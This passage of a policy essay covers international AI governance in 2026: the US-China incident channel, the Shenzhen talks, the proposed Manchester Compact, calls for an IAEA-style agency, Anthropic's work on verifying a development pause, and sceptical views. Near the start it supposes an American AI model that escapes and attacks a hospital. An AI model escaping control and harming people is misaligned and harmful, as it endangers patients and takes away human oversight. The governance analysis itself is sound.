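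Trump's rejection of an international scheme did not rule out a bilateral one. After a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so an agreement between them would cover 90% of it.

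If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington could use the incident channel to explain that it was an accident, but Beijing could not verify this. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 was meant to do. It could also grow to include notice of very large training runs, which Scher and colleagues pair with such a channel. Once each side regularly gives that notice, inspectors have something to check. Chip tracking and research on verification, which come earlier in their plan, should not wait for these arrangements.

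### Shenzhen and the Manchester Compact

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reported that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

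Bessent's version would be extremely hard to verify, for the same reasons as Mittelsteadt's example of a drone that must not fire without a human decision. Neither government has proposed inspections. The UN panel cannot study the question, because its mandate excludes military AI.

The British proposal is the only one of the three to mention checks. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026).

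Those checks could mean anything from a company hiring its own auditor to foreign inspectors in a data centre. The G20 is a promising place to discuss them because both the United States and China are members. But it works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, so another body would have to carry them out. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The proposal would be more convincing if Britain first gave its own institute a legal right to test models.

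| Body or initiative | Takes part | Main work | Any check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts; advisers from 30 countries | Summarising research | None; sets no rules |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Reports and briefs on non-military AI | None; sets no rules |
| Global Dialogue | UN member states, companies and others | Discussion | None |
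| Safety institutes' network | Ten founding members, without China | Testing models and comparing methods | None on states |
| Declaration of 21 September | 22 countries | A commitment to human control | None reported |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments | Talks and contact over incidents | None announced |
| Shenzhen talks | Two leaders | Spoken assurances | None announced |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | Principles, disclosure and oversight | "Independent checks", not yet defined |

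### The calls of 2026

Altman repeated the comparison with the IAEA at a summit in Delhi on 19 February. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as expecting that the world might need something like the agency to coordinate AI internationally, especially one able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. The quoted remark does not include the powers or the threshold that OpenAI's founders had proposed in 2023.

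Altman now seemed to think the need was more urgent, predicting early versions of superintelligence within a couple of years. The emphasis on speed is also new, and it makes the IAEA a less apt comparison. The IAEA took six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree on its Additional Protocol. An AI agency that could change its rules in weeks would need powers that governments have never given the IAEA.

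Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, examines verification in more depth. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and called for discussion of what should trigger a pause, what should end it and who should oversee it (Reuters (2026)).

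Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to another. A useful pause would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. According to the report, this is harder than counting missiles because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, chips have many other uses, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead.

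Anthropic also thought there was too little time, because verification for arms treaties took decades to develop. The whole system did take that long, but Anthropic's example, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, also shows that inspections can start quickly. Inspectors began work within weeks of the treaty taking effect in 1988, because negotiators had written the procedures into the text and both armies knew where their missiles were. AI lacks that preparation, and Anthropic promised that its research institute would help with it.

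Anthropic had a commercial interest in the proposal. It had filed for a stock market listing three days earlier, after investors valued it at $965 billion. A pause that applied to every developer would harm a leading company much less than stopping alone. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to design the checks, though it does not make the argument wrong.

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but do not ask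 anyone to slow down now.

This request is the most useful of the year's calls because it concerns the missing verification tools rather than the name of an agency. Governments could act on it without first agreeing on a limit. It is still vague about which tools should come first, who should pay, and whether companies would open their data centres for trials. Some of the signatories could have offered a data centre themselves. Some of the companies admitted outside evaluators that autumn, but this does not let one country check another.

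In September Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argued that the world had governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*). Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders that asked in May 2023 for an international AI safety body.

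Üzümcü has run an inspectorate, the OPCW, and its work in Syria shows the value of preparation. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes. Inspectors reached Damascus within three weeks, and by the following June Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. The OPCW acted this quickly because it already had trained inspectors, laboratories and agreed procedures. But Syria had not declared everything, and its forces used chemical weapons again, which is a warning about relying on declarations.

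Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, told AFP in September 2026 that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons. She wanted the United States and China to agree on AI's future and thought her friendship with Trump would help. The interview in Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) does not mention an agency or inspections. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is also a candidate. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* lists eight candidates and reports that two straw polls had produced no clear leader.

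### What governments did in reply

Some of the 2026 calls are more specific than those of 2023 because Anthropic and the company staff described the obstacle more precisely and treated verification as something people still had to build. No one described an agency in greater detail, and Altman and A-Baki said less about checking compliance than OpenAI's founders had.

Governments have responded mostly with meetings and declarations. The US government, however, can act quickly against its own companies. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues point out that officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion, without a process set by law. The suspension shows that a government can stop a company from offering a model, but it gives other countries no assurance about what the company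 is training.

The chip-tracking measure before Congress may be the closest American answer to the staff's request. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling, but the software could later help an inspectorate find chips. Washington's dialogue with Beijing could add the international part if the two governments asked their engineers to test a few methods together. By early December, they had announced no commitment to do so.

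In March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had predicted that rapid progress might become politically possible only after a crisis. The attack on Hugging Face that summer was a small test of this prediction. It alarmed companies and diplomats, and a UN brief covered it within about two months. But Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by itself, and the damage was limited. A more harmful accident might lead governments to do more, but they would then want methods that work immediately.

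### The sceptics

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because verification is practically impossible. He says advanced work may be secret, and AI spreads quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many other systems. He adds that the Pentagon understands how hard control would be (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)).

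These are good objections to a comprehensive ban, which is the proposal Kozyulin was discussing, because no inspectorate could follow every copy of every model. The objections apply less to a limit on the largest training runs, where inspectors can look for chips and buildings. Secrecy would still make cheating hard to detect there, but it would also make cheating expensive. "Practically impossible" is too strong for that kind of limit, though it is fair for strict limits on small clusters.

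Gordon Goldstein, who writes on technology and international security, is less dismissive. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) supports the attempt at arms control but believes Anthropic understated the barriers. The word "China" does not appear in the company's discussion of how to manage self-improving AI. Goldstein expects Beijing to refuse a pause and suspects it is interested in safeguards mainly as a way to reduce the American lead.

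Even if China wanted to slow the United States, an agreement could still be possible. Arms control has often appealed to the side that was behind, and the side ahead can ask for inspections in return. American officials have reason to fear that Chinese companies would only claim to have stopped while American companies actually did. Goldstein thinks any pause would have to include controls on the chip supply chain and physical verification. That would suit Washington while most advanced chips still come from companies it can influence, but this advantage will shrink as Huawei makes more of its own chips.

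Goldstein wrote in June, before the September dialogue and the meeting in Shenzhen. China has since been willing to talk about controlling AI, which readers of Goldstein's article might not have expected. Neither government has publicly offered to let the other count its chips.
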